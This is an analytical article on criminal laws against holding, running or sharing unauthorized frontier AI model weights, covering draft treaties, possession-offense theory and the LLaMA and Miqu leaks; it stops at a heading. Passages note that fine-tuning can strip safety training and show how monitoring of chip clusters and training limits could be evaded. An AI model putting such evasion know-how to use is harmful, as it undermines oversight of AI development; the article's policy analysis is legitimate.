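# Criminal laws against possessing, hosting or distributing unauthorized frontier AI models

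## Model weights, exclusive development agreements and the acts a law could forbid

An exclusive development agreement is an international agreement that lets one joint body develop frontier AI models, the most capable ones at any given time, and bans everyone else from doing so. The ban applies to training, the process that produces a model. A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Some frontier models will predate the agreement, someone may train another in secret, and a country that never signed may publish its own for anyone to download. A state that wanted to control copies of these models could make it a crime to hold, run, host or share them. Whether it should depends partly on how AI models work and partly on whether people should be punished for possessing things, a much older question on which criminal lawyers still disagree.

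### What is in the file

A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, the developer gives the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the network gets one wrong. After enough rounds, the weights hold what the model has learned. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

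Inference happens after training, when someone gives the finished model a question and it computes an answer from the weights. This also takes chips, but a single user needs a tiny fraction of what the developer needed. Copying the weights takes no special chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the size of the top open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) at about 1 terabyte. An ordinary external drive holds that much. The paper also notes that developers keep copies on many machines and save many intermediate versions during training, and that nobody yet knows how to verify that a developer has deleted its weights.

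People who have the file can also change it. Post-training is further training of a model that already works, and fine-tuning is one form of it. A law firm might fine-tune a model on legal drafting, and a malicious user might fine-tune the same model to undo the safety training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes quantization as reducing memory traffic and speeding up inference but losing some accuracy. Fine-tuning and quantization both produce a derivative model, a new file with different numbers that obviously came from the original.

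Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, so the person doing it may never handle the teacher's weights. The AI Safety Report cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models using as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art models. A statute that forbade "copies and derivatives" of a listed model would cover a quantized version but could easily miss a distilled one.

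### Why anyone wants a single developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) give the fullest early version of the idea in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Only their consortium would be allowed to train models above a set amount of computation, for which they suggest 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). Member states would make cloud-computing companies block larger runs by anyone else. They give two main reasons for a monopoly. First, a model can gain dangerous abilities during training, so checking it afterwards may be too late. Second, competition favours developers who skip safety work, since safer designs are likely to be slower and less capable, whereas a developer without rivals would be freer to stop and wait. Members would share the benefits, which would give states a reason to join. *Taking control* (2023), a related proposal, combines the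 same consortium with a global cap on computing power so that the consortium would not be racing anyone.

Hausenloy and colleagues expressly leave aside the legislation that would enforce the ban, but it would have to account for their plan to lower the computation threshold over time. They propose this because they expect improved algorithms to reach the same ability with less computation. Under a ban on training, a developer can check the current limit before starting. If a ban on holding weights used the same threshold, every reduction would make it illegal to hold some files that were lawful the day before.

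### Where unauthorized weights come from

Unauthorized weights are those of a frontier-scale model trained by anyone other than the exclusive developer. Theft of the exclusive developer's own weights is a separate problem, closer to espionage. Hausenloy and colleagues would bind the developer's scientists to secrecy under threat of imprisonment.

If a developer trained a model before the agreement, neither the developer nor the people who downloaded it broke the law. Criminal law does not normally punish an act that was lawful when the person did it. A legislature can formally respect that rule by punishing people for keeping the file after a certain date, rather than for downloading it. Holders still need notice of the change, time to comply and a safe way to do so. If a business depends on the model, there is also the question of whether to compensate it.

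A developer who later trains a model in breach of the agreement is guilty, having known about the ban or had every reason to. Guilt is harder to judge for people who download the model. Someone who finds the file on a repository sees a name, a size and perhaps a description written by the developer, who has a motive to lie about how much computation went into the model. An ordinary downloader probably would not know that the model breached the ban, so the fairness of punishing them depends mostly on what the prosecutor has to prove about their state of mind.

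A developer in a state that has not joined the agreement may publish a model openly without breaking any law at home. A member state can't easily punish that developer, so it would mostly enforce its law against its own residents and companies, for downloading a model that is legal and perhaps popular in a neighbouring country. They may not know the download is illegal, because the download page looks the same in both countries.

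### The acts, and what else an offense needs

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what a downloader can do out of the original developer's sight: copy the model, modify it, fine-tune it, host it independently or pass it on. A statute could forbid some of these and not others. The candidates are:

- Holding: keeping the file on a device or account that one controls.
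- Running: inference, for oneself or for customers who send in questions over the internet.
- Altering: making a derivative model by fine-tuning, quantization or merging with another model.
- Hosting: storing the file for others and making it available, as a model repository does.
- Distributing: publishing, selling or handing over a copy.
- Importing: bringing a copy in from abroad, which for a file mostly means clicking a link to a foreign server.

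These acts can overlap. Downloading a model from abroad imports it and also begins possession of it. Some file-sharing programs upload pieces of a file to strangers while still downloading it, so a person who only meant to get a copy has also distributed one.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, drew up its own list of options in 2024. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* includes bans on wide distribution, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, and rules on who may perform inference or fine-tuning. The licence for receiving firms comes closest to a rule about holding weights. NTIA also notes that if other countries able to build such models do not restrict them, the risks will persist whatever restrictions the United States adopts.

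Besides the prohibited act, an offense has a mental element, meaning what the accused must have known or intended. Purpose is the hardest for a prosecutor to prove (for example, that the accused kept the file in order to help an attack), followed by knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Under strict liability, the accused's state of mind does not matter. The statute also needs a threshold that limits it to frontier models, and defenses, which might cover licensed researchers, people who surrender a copy promptly, or everyone during a grace period. Finally, it needs a penalty, which could range from a small fine to years in prison, probably with an order to destroy the file.

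Even "holding" needs a definition, because a person can "constructively" possess an object without touching or owning it, as Dubber (2001) explains in *Policing Possession*, a critique of American possession law. In New York, exercising dominion or control over the object is enough. Under that test, an IT administrator with the password to a shared server might possess every file on it.

### Somebody with a drive in a drawer

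In an invented case, Inês translates technical manuals in Porto. In 2027 she downloads an open-weight frontier model to an external drive, as its licence allows. She fine-tunes it on twenty years of her own translations, quantizes the result so it can run on a cheaper rented server, and pays a backup company to copy the drive every night. In 2029 Portugal joins an exclusive development agreement and its parliament passes a law against unauthorized weights, but Inês is busy and misses the news.

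When the law takes effect, she has copies of the model in three places and has done nothing new. If the law forbids only distribution, she has committed no offense. If it forbids running the model, she commits one the next time she runs it. A ban on altering the model would apply to her only if it covered changes made in 2027. A ban on possession would make her an offender immediately, and perhaps also the backup company, which stores her files but may be unable to read them.

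Her liability then depends on the other parts of the offense. If the prosecutor must prove that she knew the model was over the threshold, she is probably safe until somebody tells her, but under strict liability she is already guilty. A six-month grace period would help if she learned of it in time. She could wipe the drive, but that would not prove she has no other copy, and she would lose the fine-tuned version, which contains twenty years of her work. If she instead downloaded the model in 2030 from a country outside the agreement, her possession would not have begun lawfully and she would be less sympathetic, though she might know just as little about the law.

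### Why punish possession at all

Legislatures punish possession of many things. Dubber counted 153 possession offenses in New York law alone, covering guns, drugs, burglar's tools, slugs for coin machines and graffiti instruments.

One reason for such laws is that they can stop conduct that raises the chance of harm before any harm occurs. Legislators already do this with drunk driving, attempts and most possession offenses, which Husak (1995), in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, calls "nonconsummate" because, unlike theft or battery, they don't harm somebody every time. The reason is somewhat stronger for model weights because publishing them is irreversible. The AI Safety Report notes that hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but motivated users can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A law that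 applies only after misuse will therefore come too late to stop copies from spreading.

The other reason is that possession is easier to prove than use, because a search may be enough to convict, whereas proving use requires a prosecutor to reconstruct what happened. Dubber describes a New York defendant who was acquitted of several burglary charges but received twenty-five years to life for possessing the property stolen in that same burglary. In 1998, possession offenses led to 106,565 arrests in the state, of which 295 ended in a verdict by a judge or jury (129 of them acquittals). Over 33,000 of those arrested went to prison or jail, nearly all after guilty pleas.

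It is unclear how much of this applies to AI models. The possession offenses Dubber describes are easy to detect because police search cars and pat down pockets. Those searches would not reveal model weights on an encrypted drive, and getting into the drive would be harder than finding a gun under a car seat. Once investigators had decrypted it, possession might still be easier to prove than use, because they would not need to show what the owner had asked the model to do.

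The standard objection to possession offenses is that they punish people who have harmed no one. Husak considers a man who possesses burglar's tools and concludes that this violates nobody's rights, neither his neighbour's nor those of people he might one day rob, until somebody uses the tools. Dubber thinks American law has drifted from punishing people for what they did to disposing of people who look dangerous. He thinks possession offenses are the main instrument for this, partly because prosecutors often don't have to prove what the accused knew.

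Husak wants to limit these offenses rather than abolish them, and he thinks the one about burglar's tools is probably justified. The offense must aim to prevent a result that would be a crime if someone caused it on purpose, and the offender must be seriously culpable with respect to that result. The conduct must make the result more likely, which may take data to establish. It must also not be too remote from the result, because a person who is still several steps from doing damage can choose to take precautions. Someone who takes hold of an illegal weapon to destroy it or give it to the police should not be guilty.

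An offense covering model weights meets some of these limits better than others. A ban on simple possession does not specify the harm it is meant to prevent, so one has to guess. Deliberately causing a biological attack is plainly a crime, but the case is weaker if the harm is damage to the exclusive developer's monopoly. The harm is also remote in Inês's case, since she would have to become a very different person before her translation model hurt anyone. Supporters could reply that a thief could take the drive even if she never changed, though that seems more like a reason to require her to secure it. They might also cite Husak's exception for radioactive material, whose illegal possession he thinks is harmful whatever the owner does with it. Whether any model is comparable is a factual question, but a stored drive does not emit anything harmful, as radioactive material does.

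If ten thousand people already have the same file, one more copy adds almost nothing to the risk, yet the ten thousand copies together may create the risk the law is meant to prevent. Husak sees the same problem in pollution, where many small contributions add up to the harm, and suggests that licensing may suit such cases better.

Some critics argue that the law should not regulate model weights at all. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption, which spreads as easily as any other data, and contrasts both with centrifuges, which inspectors can find and count. On this view, governments should control hardware instead, because restricting access to models pushes the problem into places that are harder to see. Supporters of criminal laws on weights can answer that hardware controls do little about an existing model that runs on machines people already own.

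If an agreement gives one body the sole right to train frontier models, legislators must decide whether it also needs criminal offenses for model weights, and which acts those offenses should cover. Legislators have faced similar questions about encryption software, hacking tools, gun designs and images of child abuse. Each time they had to decide which act to forbid, whom to hold liable and what to do about copies already in circulation.

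## What draft international agreements say about weights

No government has signed an exclusive development agreement, so its rules on weights exist only in proposals. Most of the proposed rules concern training and chips. One draft treaty also bans possession, using a single word that it does not define. The most detailed draft would let people keep running the models they already have, based on a 2025 judgment that those models were not dangerous to run.

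### One word in a draft treaty

Hausenloy and colleagues describe their consortium's exclusivity as a monopoly on advanced development combined with "nonproliferation of AI models everywhere else". That phrase could cover copies of finished models, but they would enforce it only through the cap on training runs and controls on the supply of chips. Neither would affect a person with a downloaded model and a few chips. The consortium would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models, but in describing this work they don't mention what the companies that built those models should do with their own copies.

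To prevent leaks, Hausenloy and colleagues propose security measures at the consortium's own site, which include keeping computers off the internet, limiting researchers to knowledge of their own part of the work, and vetting results before anyone shares them. These measures would protect the consortium's models, but not a model that another company had already published. *Taking control* also gives the consortium the job of preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI, which again concerns development rather than holding weights. Hausenloy and colleagues left legislation for later, so none of this shows that they opposed an offense for holding weights.

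A month later, one of them, Miotti (2023), went much further in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*. His draft Article II would require every member state to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. His abstract mentions only the ban on development.

Miotti's Article II would cover many existing model files. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many were already public. Applied literally, Article II would make Inês, the translator with a model on her drive, an offender in any member state that enforced it with criminal law. Her neighbour who asks a large chatbot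 for a recipe would also be an offender, because the article prohibits "use" as well.

Miotti defines "compute" and "whistleblower" but not "possession", so it is unclear whether Inês's backup company would be liable too. His articles on obligations and enforcement contain no grace period, no exception for older models and no penalty. The duty falls on states, which could meet it with licences, fines or prison terms, whereas members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime must make certain acts involving hacking tools criminal. As in the consortium plan, the threshold would come down over time, so files that had been lawful could become unlawful. Member states of Miotti's treaty would lower it at conferences held at least once a year.

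Smaller models would also be regulated. Anyone "developing or using" a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards, for which Miotti suggests information security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. These demands are reasonable for a company but would be odd for an individual user, such as a freelance translator.

His Article IV requires states to prepare for emergencies, including the spread of a dangerous model. His example of a response is withdrawing online access to the model, which would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

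### Securing the monopoly's own weights

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) says one benefit of an international project with at least a short-term monopoly is that weights might be easier to protect. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The note, which its author calls work in progress, also says an international project could have better security than private companies, because governments would be more involved, but worse security than a project run by the United States alone, because more countries would take part.

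The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban frontier training outside the project. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt its weights and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. This is meant to stop the United States from seizing the system. The project would also have strong security to keep outsiders from stealing it.

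The project could also release weights with a two-thirds majority of votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could block a release but not approve one alone. If the project released a model above the size limit in a criminal law, a law based only on size would punish people for downloading what the exclusive developer had published. To avoid this, the law would have to exempt models trained by the project or include a list of authorized releases, and downloaders would need a way to check whether a model was exempt.

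Countries outside the project would count as "in good standing" if they stopped training frontier models. In return, they would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI and could trade in AI products. A country could apparently qualify while its companies kept distributing models they had trained earlier. Forethought imagines American allies threatening to sell weights to China if the United States refuses to join, and a country could carry out that threat without ever having trained a model illegally.

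### A halt with detailed limits

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for stopping the development of superintelligence. They define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress, rather than giving one developer exclusive rights. The draft mentions a jointly monitored development project only as a possible condition for ending the halt, perhaps decades later. Existing weights pose the same problem under a halt as under an exclusive developer, and this draft has by far the most detailed rules for them.

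Its main limits apply to the computation used in training. The last column shows how long sixteen Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, would take to reach each limit at peak speed.

| Computation in one training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Report beforehand; American and Chinese inspectors must approve | 7.3 to 73 days |
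| Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned if it is post-training; new models may continue under supervision | More than 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned for new models as well | More than 2 years |

Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so Inês's fine-tuning would come under the stricter ban.

The other limit is on hardware. A group of chips with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s, or more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes (GB), would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, connected by fast links, or working together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals owned that many. Smaller groups could stay where they were as long as nobody combined them, moved them to avoid monitoring, or used them for prohibited training.

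In their notes to Article IV, Scher and colleagues explain why existing models have a separate limit. They think that, because so many of these models are public, it is not feasible to stop people from using them, but it is feasible to stop people from heavily modifying them. They therefore give up on controlling the files and try to stop owners from improving the models. Inês considers this agreement much more lenient than Miotti's.

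The draft agreement is also lenient towards models trained in breach of it. A state that discovers an illegal training run must report it to the coalition's technical body and halt it if it is still going. If the run has already finished, Article IV doesn't require anyone to delete the weights, surrender them or stop using them. The article also lets the technical body ask for a copy of any model from a declared run, which increases the number of copies.

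Article VIII comes closer to a distribution offense, but it covers research. States must not assist or share prohibited research, including by publishing or hosting it. This research includes work on better training methods, training across scattered chips, and more efficient chips. If weights are read as the product of a method rather than a description of one, a developer could break the rule by publishing the technical report on a new model but not by publishing the model. A court might disagree, since engineers can learn something about a method by studying what it produced, so it would be better for the drafters to settle the point.

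Article IX requires each state to penalize restricted research and to pass any statutes needed to do so, but it does not cover people who merely hold weights. The penalties must be proportionate but strong enough to deter. The commentary cites as a precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which provided for prison terms for disclosing nuclear secrets. A footnote suggests that states might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

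A legislature that wanted to punish holders could still borrow from Article IX of the draft, which gives researchers a secure way to report dangerous discoveries they make by accident. A similar channel for people who come across prohibited weights would address Husak's point about people who hand in an illegal weapon. Legislators should be more wary of Article II, which presumes that anyone who develops AI above the limits without authorization is trying to create superintelligence. If a statute extended that presumption to holders, prosecutors would no longer have to prove purpose, and the law would presume that Inês was trying to create superintelligence.

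Article XV, on withdrawal, comes closest to a rule on weights. A state that leaves must help the others confirm that it can no longer train or deploy systems above the agreement's thresholds, in particular by giving up or disabling its large chip clusters. The article doesn't mention models the state has already trained, which it could still run on small clusters or publish. If the others wanted to confirm that the state could no longer deploy those models, they would have to ask for the weights too.

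The coalition could add a rule against holding weights later. Its technical body can define more "dangerous AI activities" and, in an emergency, change the thresholds for thirty days without prior approval. A ban on holding weights would probably be too large a change for this procedure and would need an amendment that both the United States and China accepted. For now, Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries agree on standards for open weights with biological and similar weapons in mind, but they don't say what the standards should contain. The priorities were the same in April 2026, when MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a statement of its position on AI governance, listed chips, the publication of algorithmic improvements and the work of key researchers as things for an agreement to control.

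### What someone could do with sixteen H100s

Sixteen H100s, the most that an individual may keep at home under the draft, have enough memory to run a downloaded model with one trillion weights. To answer questions at a reasonable speed, the chips must hold all the weights in their own memory. Each H100 has 80 GB, for a total of 1,280 GB. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, the model takes up about 1,000 GB, leaving about 280 GB for the temporary data that inference produces. At 4 bits per weight, it would need only about 500 GB and would fit on seven chips, which cost about $220,000 at 2025 prices.

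The memory limit makes very large models inconvenient for private owners to run, but not impossible. A model with three trillion weights takes up about 1,500 GB even at 4 bits per weight, which exceeds the limit. The owner could compress it to 3 bits and lose more quality, or keep part of it in ordinary computer memory and wait much longer for answers. They could also rent space in a declared facility. The draft expressly allows such facilities to run old models, and inspectors there would be checking for illegal training.

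Training is limited by time. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second at peak speed in 16-bit numbers, the agreement's standard, so 10^22 operations would take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Scher and colleagues get the same figure by assuming 8-bit operations, which are twice as fast, at half of peak speed.

A week is enough time for a lot of fine-tuning. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of one. If Inês translated 2,500 words a day for twenty years, she has about 12.5 million words, or perhaps 20 million tokens. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on all of them once would take about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is just over 1% of what she could use without telling anyone, and would take the sixteen chips about two hours at peak speed. Adjusting every weight needs several times more memory than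 running the model, so she would probably leave the original alone and train a small add-on. Removing a model's safety training would probably take much less text.

Without exceeding any limit in the draft, this person could store any number of models, including illegally trained ones, because storage drives don't count as AI chips. Still within the limits, they could also run a trillion-weight model continuously, fine-tune it for a week, quantize it and post the result online. The host would need storage and an internet connection, but might not own any AI chips.

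They could also exceed the limits fairly easily. Scher and colleagues defend the sixteen-chip limit partly on the grounds that reaching 10^24 FLOP would take two years, which they call somewhat impractical. But post-training an existing model becomes illegal at 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips can reach in 73 days, and a patient owner could do that in secret. It's also unclear from the draft's definitions whether successive runs on one model are added together. If they aren't, ten one-week runs, each possibly by a different person, could do the work of the prohibited one.

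The authorities would find it hard to notice a cluster of sixteen H100s, which draws about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Article V gives states 120 days to locate every cluster over the limit, but the appendix on finding chips puts the time at up to two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s, and lists the time needed to register a single H100 as "never".

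### Running models under a ban on training

The best argument for a weights offense is that hardware rules aimed at training don't cover people who run a finished model on a handful of chips. If running one of these models could do serious harm, some rule has to apply to the model itself. An offense of holding, running or sharing the weights would apply whatever kind or amount of hardware someone used.

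Making possession a crime wouldn't make people who have copies easier to find. Police would have as much trouble detecting a prohibited file on a drive as inspectors would have detecting eight chips in a basement. The offense would mostly affect those who are already visible, such as companies that offer the model to customers and hosts that list it publicly. It could still be worthwhile because it would make the model much less convenient to get, but a ban on hosting and commercial use might achieve nearly as much without criminalizing people who only keep a copy.

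One alternative is to monitor inference. AI companies already do this to some extent, for instance to detect users who want help with biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues aren't sure how comprehensive the monitoring is. Inspectors could demand similar monitoring in declared facilities, but dangerous inference would be harder to spot than illegal training. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors can prevent it by requiring slow cables. To know whether inference is dangerous, somebody has to know what people are asking the model to do.

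Monitoring wouldn't reach small private clusters unless the chips themselves supported it. Scher and colleagues discuss chips that an authority could switch off remotely, or that would stop working without regular approval from several countries. Based on an earlier estimate, they expect the technology for secure remote monitoring to take another two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would then have to build it into new chips or add it to old ones. They doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary consumer computers, and say it would be wrong to try.

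The other option is to accept old models, as the draft does. This costs less to enforce, is less intrusive, and spares people like Inês. It may also be fairer than a weights offense based on training FLOP. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes training limits like those in the MIRI draft and expects AI to keep improving under them as developers find better data and algorithms. According to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computation needed for a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match one that takes 9 × 10^24 today. A possession offense with a threshold of 10^24 would then punish Inês for her old model while her neighbour lawfully ran a better one. The MIRI draft bans research into such improvements to prevent this, so whether it happens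 depends on how well the research ban works.

Finke also envisions raising the limit in steps as AI becomes safer to develop. After each increase, governments would have to decide whether to pardon people convicted of possessing a file that had since become legal.

Accepting old models has a drawback, because a model can become more useful while its weights stay the same. Scher and colleagues point out in their notes on Article XIII that a new way of writing instructions could make an old AI perform much better. The agreement does not count that as training or as a new training method. The article lets the technical body test models from declared training under the agreement, but not an old model that nobody has retrained. This matters more the longer an agreement lasts. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims for a solution that holds for at least 20 years, which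 would give people a long time to experiment with the files already in circulation when it began.

Above all, the models have to be safe to run now. Scher and colleagues' framework concentrates on training, but they write that an agreement would also have to control inference if someone had already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe through inference or automate much of AI research. As of August 2025, they thought existing models did not "obviously" seem capable enough for running them to bring superintelligence much closer.

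By October 2026 that judgement was fourteen months old, and the models available to download had changed. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap held steady, Chinese models caught up with the American models of August 2025 around March 2026, and by October they matched the American models of March. Many of the leading Chinese models have open weights, so the best models a private person can download are probably stronger than any that Scher and colleagues had in mind when they decided old models could be left alone.

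The 2025 judgement therefore can't support an agreement that starts now, although this doesn't show that the newer models are dangerous, and the seven-month gap is a rough average that may not hold for every ability. Negotiators would have to test the strongest models already available for download, with their safety training removed, since some holders would remove it. If one of them failed, then by the draft's reasoning the agreement would need controls on inference, which the draft warns would be more invasive.

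## The LLaMA leak and the law on stolen weights

American law already makes it a crime, in some circumstances, to possess a model one knows to be stolen. Real leaks are the easiest way to see how far the law reaches. The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a set of language models from Meta, Facebook's parent company. The weights were on the open internet about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers.

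### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It sent a download link to researchers whose applications for access it approved. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent of the whole set, about 219 GB, on the anonymous message board 4chan. A torrent lets people download a large file in pieces from each other's computers, so the owner can't stop it by shutting down one server. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary model. CyberScoop reported that somebody also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

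On 6 March, a programmer known as shawwn told a journalist how he had obtained and shared the weights. His torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the pieces that had already arrived and found the leaker's original download link from Meta, which still worked. He used it to download the weights from Meta's servers, at a speed fast enough to fetch all 219 GB in about 17 minutes. He told other people about the link, and Meta shut it within two hours. Ninety minutes later, he had put a full copy on a storage service that charges nothing for downloads. He assumed that thousands of people used it.

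He also thought Meta could identify the leaker, because it had probably generated a separate link for each researcher. If Meta did identify the leaker, no prosecution appears to have followed.

On 20 March, 17 days after the torrent appeared, a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice against shawwn's repository, llama-dl (Meta, 2023). The firm asked GitHub to cut off access and take action against the account holder. Other users had copied the repository, and the firm, which had looked at some of the copies, alleged that all or most infringed to the same extent. GitHub therefore applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories. Judging by shawwn's account, llama-dl offered a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere. If so, the takedown made LLaMA harder to find but removed few or no copies of the weights, and people could still use the torrent.

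Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on 6 June (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how little the company had done to protect it. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to track the copies, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's computers instead. They also requested any takedown notices or cease and desist letters. They accepted that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws, but complained that LLaMA would write a note from a fake son asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. VentureBeat quoted experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. The senators asked only about Meta's conduct and proposed no penalty for people who had downloaded the model.

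By June, developers had built a good deal on LLaMA. Stanford researchers had fine-tuned its smallest version to follow instructions to make Alpaca. They held back Alpaca's weights while they talked to Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* described this as ironic, since bad actors would use the leaked model anyway. Another academic group released its model, Vicuna, as a file of differences from LLaMA's weights. People who had LLaMA could add the differences to its weights to get Vicuna, but the file was useless without LLaMA. A ban on distributing derivative models might not cover such a file unless the drafters had thought of it.

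Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak, and the company soon began publishing weights for anyone to download. Meta (2024) told the US Copyright Office that people had downloaded Llama 3 more than 1.2 million times within a week of its release and shared over 600 derivatives.

### Miqu, which its owner left online

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded an unexplained model to Hugging Face, a repository for AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The upload, *miqu-1-70b*, included three quantized versions of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. Users suspected that the model came from Mistral, a French AI company, partly because it used the same prompt format. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that it was an old Mistral model, trained from Meta's Llama 2, and that an employee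 of an early customer had leaked it. Mensch said the copy had a watermark, which presumably allowed Mistral to identify the customer.

Mistral could have sent a takedown notice, as Meta had, but Mensch instead suggested on the model's page that the uploader "might consider attribution". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* found no sign that the company planned to remove the files, and they were still there in March 2025.

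Altered copies lasted longer. *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), published on 30 January, is a version that another user converted back to 16 bits per weight. It takes up about 138 GB, but the conversion can't restore the accuracy lost in quantization. A commercial service still listed it in June 2026. *miquliz 120b GGUF*, a merger of Miqu with another model, was online in August 2026 with a warning in capitals that it was based on a leaked asset and had no licence. Neither matches the leaked files byte for byte, so a host searching for exact copies would miss both.

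Mistral's relaxed attitude did little harm, because the model was old. But only the owner or its agent can send a copyright notice, and the owner may care less about a leak once the model stops making money. A government worried about what people could do with the model might want it removed even if the owner didn't care.

### No confirmed theft since

No leak or theft of a leading developer's weights in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been confirmed. Most of the incidents that made the news did not involve weights. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that documents leaked by accident in March revealed the existence of Anthropic's Mythos. In April a small group on the chat service Discord reportedly began using a preview of Mythos without permission. *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Dangerous New Mythos AI* (Landymore)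 relays a source's claim that the group guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had stored other models. The group could query the model, but nothing in the account suggests that they copied it.

In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation of American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation doesn't require the weights. A month later, federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with bugging an executive conference room, allegedly to capture confidential conversations about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

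The one upload that might have been a real leak is unconfirmed and hard to believe. In November, burner22, in *numbat*, claimed to have a copy of Anthropic's next large model, taken partway through training. The uploader describes about 14 trillion weights in 772 pieces totalling 7.72 terabytes, but the page lists only the first piece. The size is plausible, since 14 trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 7 terabytes and this type of quantization needs some extra data, but a hoaxer could have worked that out too.

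Anthropic takes the risk seriously. UA.News' *Anthropic зупинила навчання ШІ-моделі більш ніж на місяць*, relaying Channel NewsAsia, reports that the company said in its stock market filing that it had delayed training a new base model by more than a month. It used the time to strengthen its protection against theft of weights and other intellectual property.

### What a copy costs

A file of 1,000 GB contains 8 trillion bits. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, sending it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection, it takes about 22 hours. The same sum for the files in these leaks, assuming the connection runs at full speed throughout:

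| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miqu, largest version | 48.8 GB | 6.5 minutes | 65 minutes |
| LLaMA, all four sizes | 219 GB | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| A 1-terabyte model | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| numbat, as claimed | 7,720 GB | 17 hours | 7.1 days |

If everyone who has the 1,000 GB file sends it to one new person every 2.2 hours, the number of copies doubles each time and reaches 1,024 after ten rounds, or 22 hours. A torrent can be faster because people share pieces before they have the whole file. A company that took 17 days to send its first notice, as Meta apparently did, would be far too late.

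Running a model costs much more than storing it. A 4-bit trillion-weight model needs seven H100s, which cost about $220,000, over a thousand times the price of a $200 drive to store it. Smaller models are far cheaper to run. gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported that one person loaded the smallest LLaMA into about 22 GB of graphics memory, which a high-end gaming computer can provide. shawwn said that a single Nvidia A100 chip, at about $2 an hour, was enough for the largest version.

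For the biggest models, far more people can afford to keep a copy than to buy the hardware to run it. A ban on possession would cover everyone who keeps a copy, including people who only collect them. Those without the hardware could still rent chips later or wait for prices to fall.

### When having a stolen model is a crime

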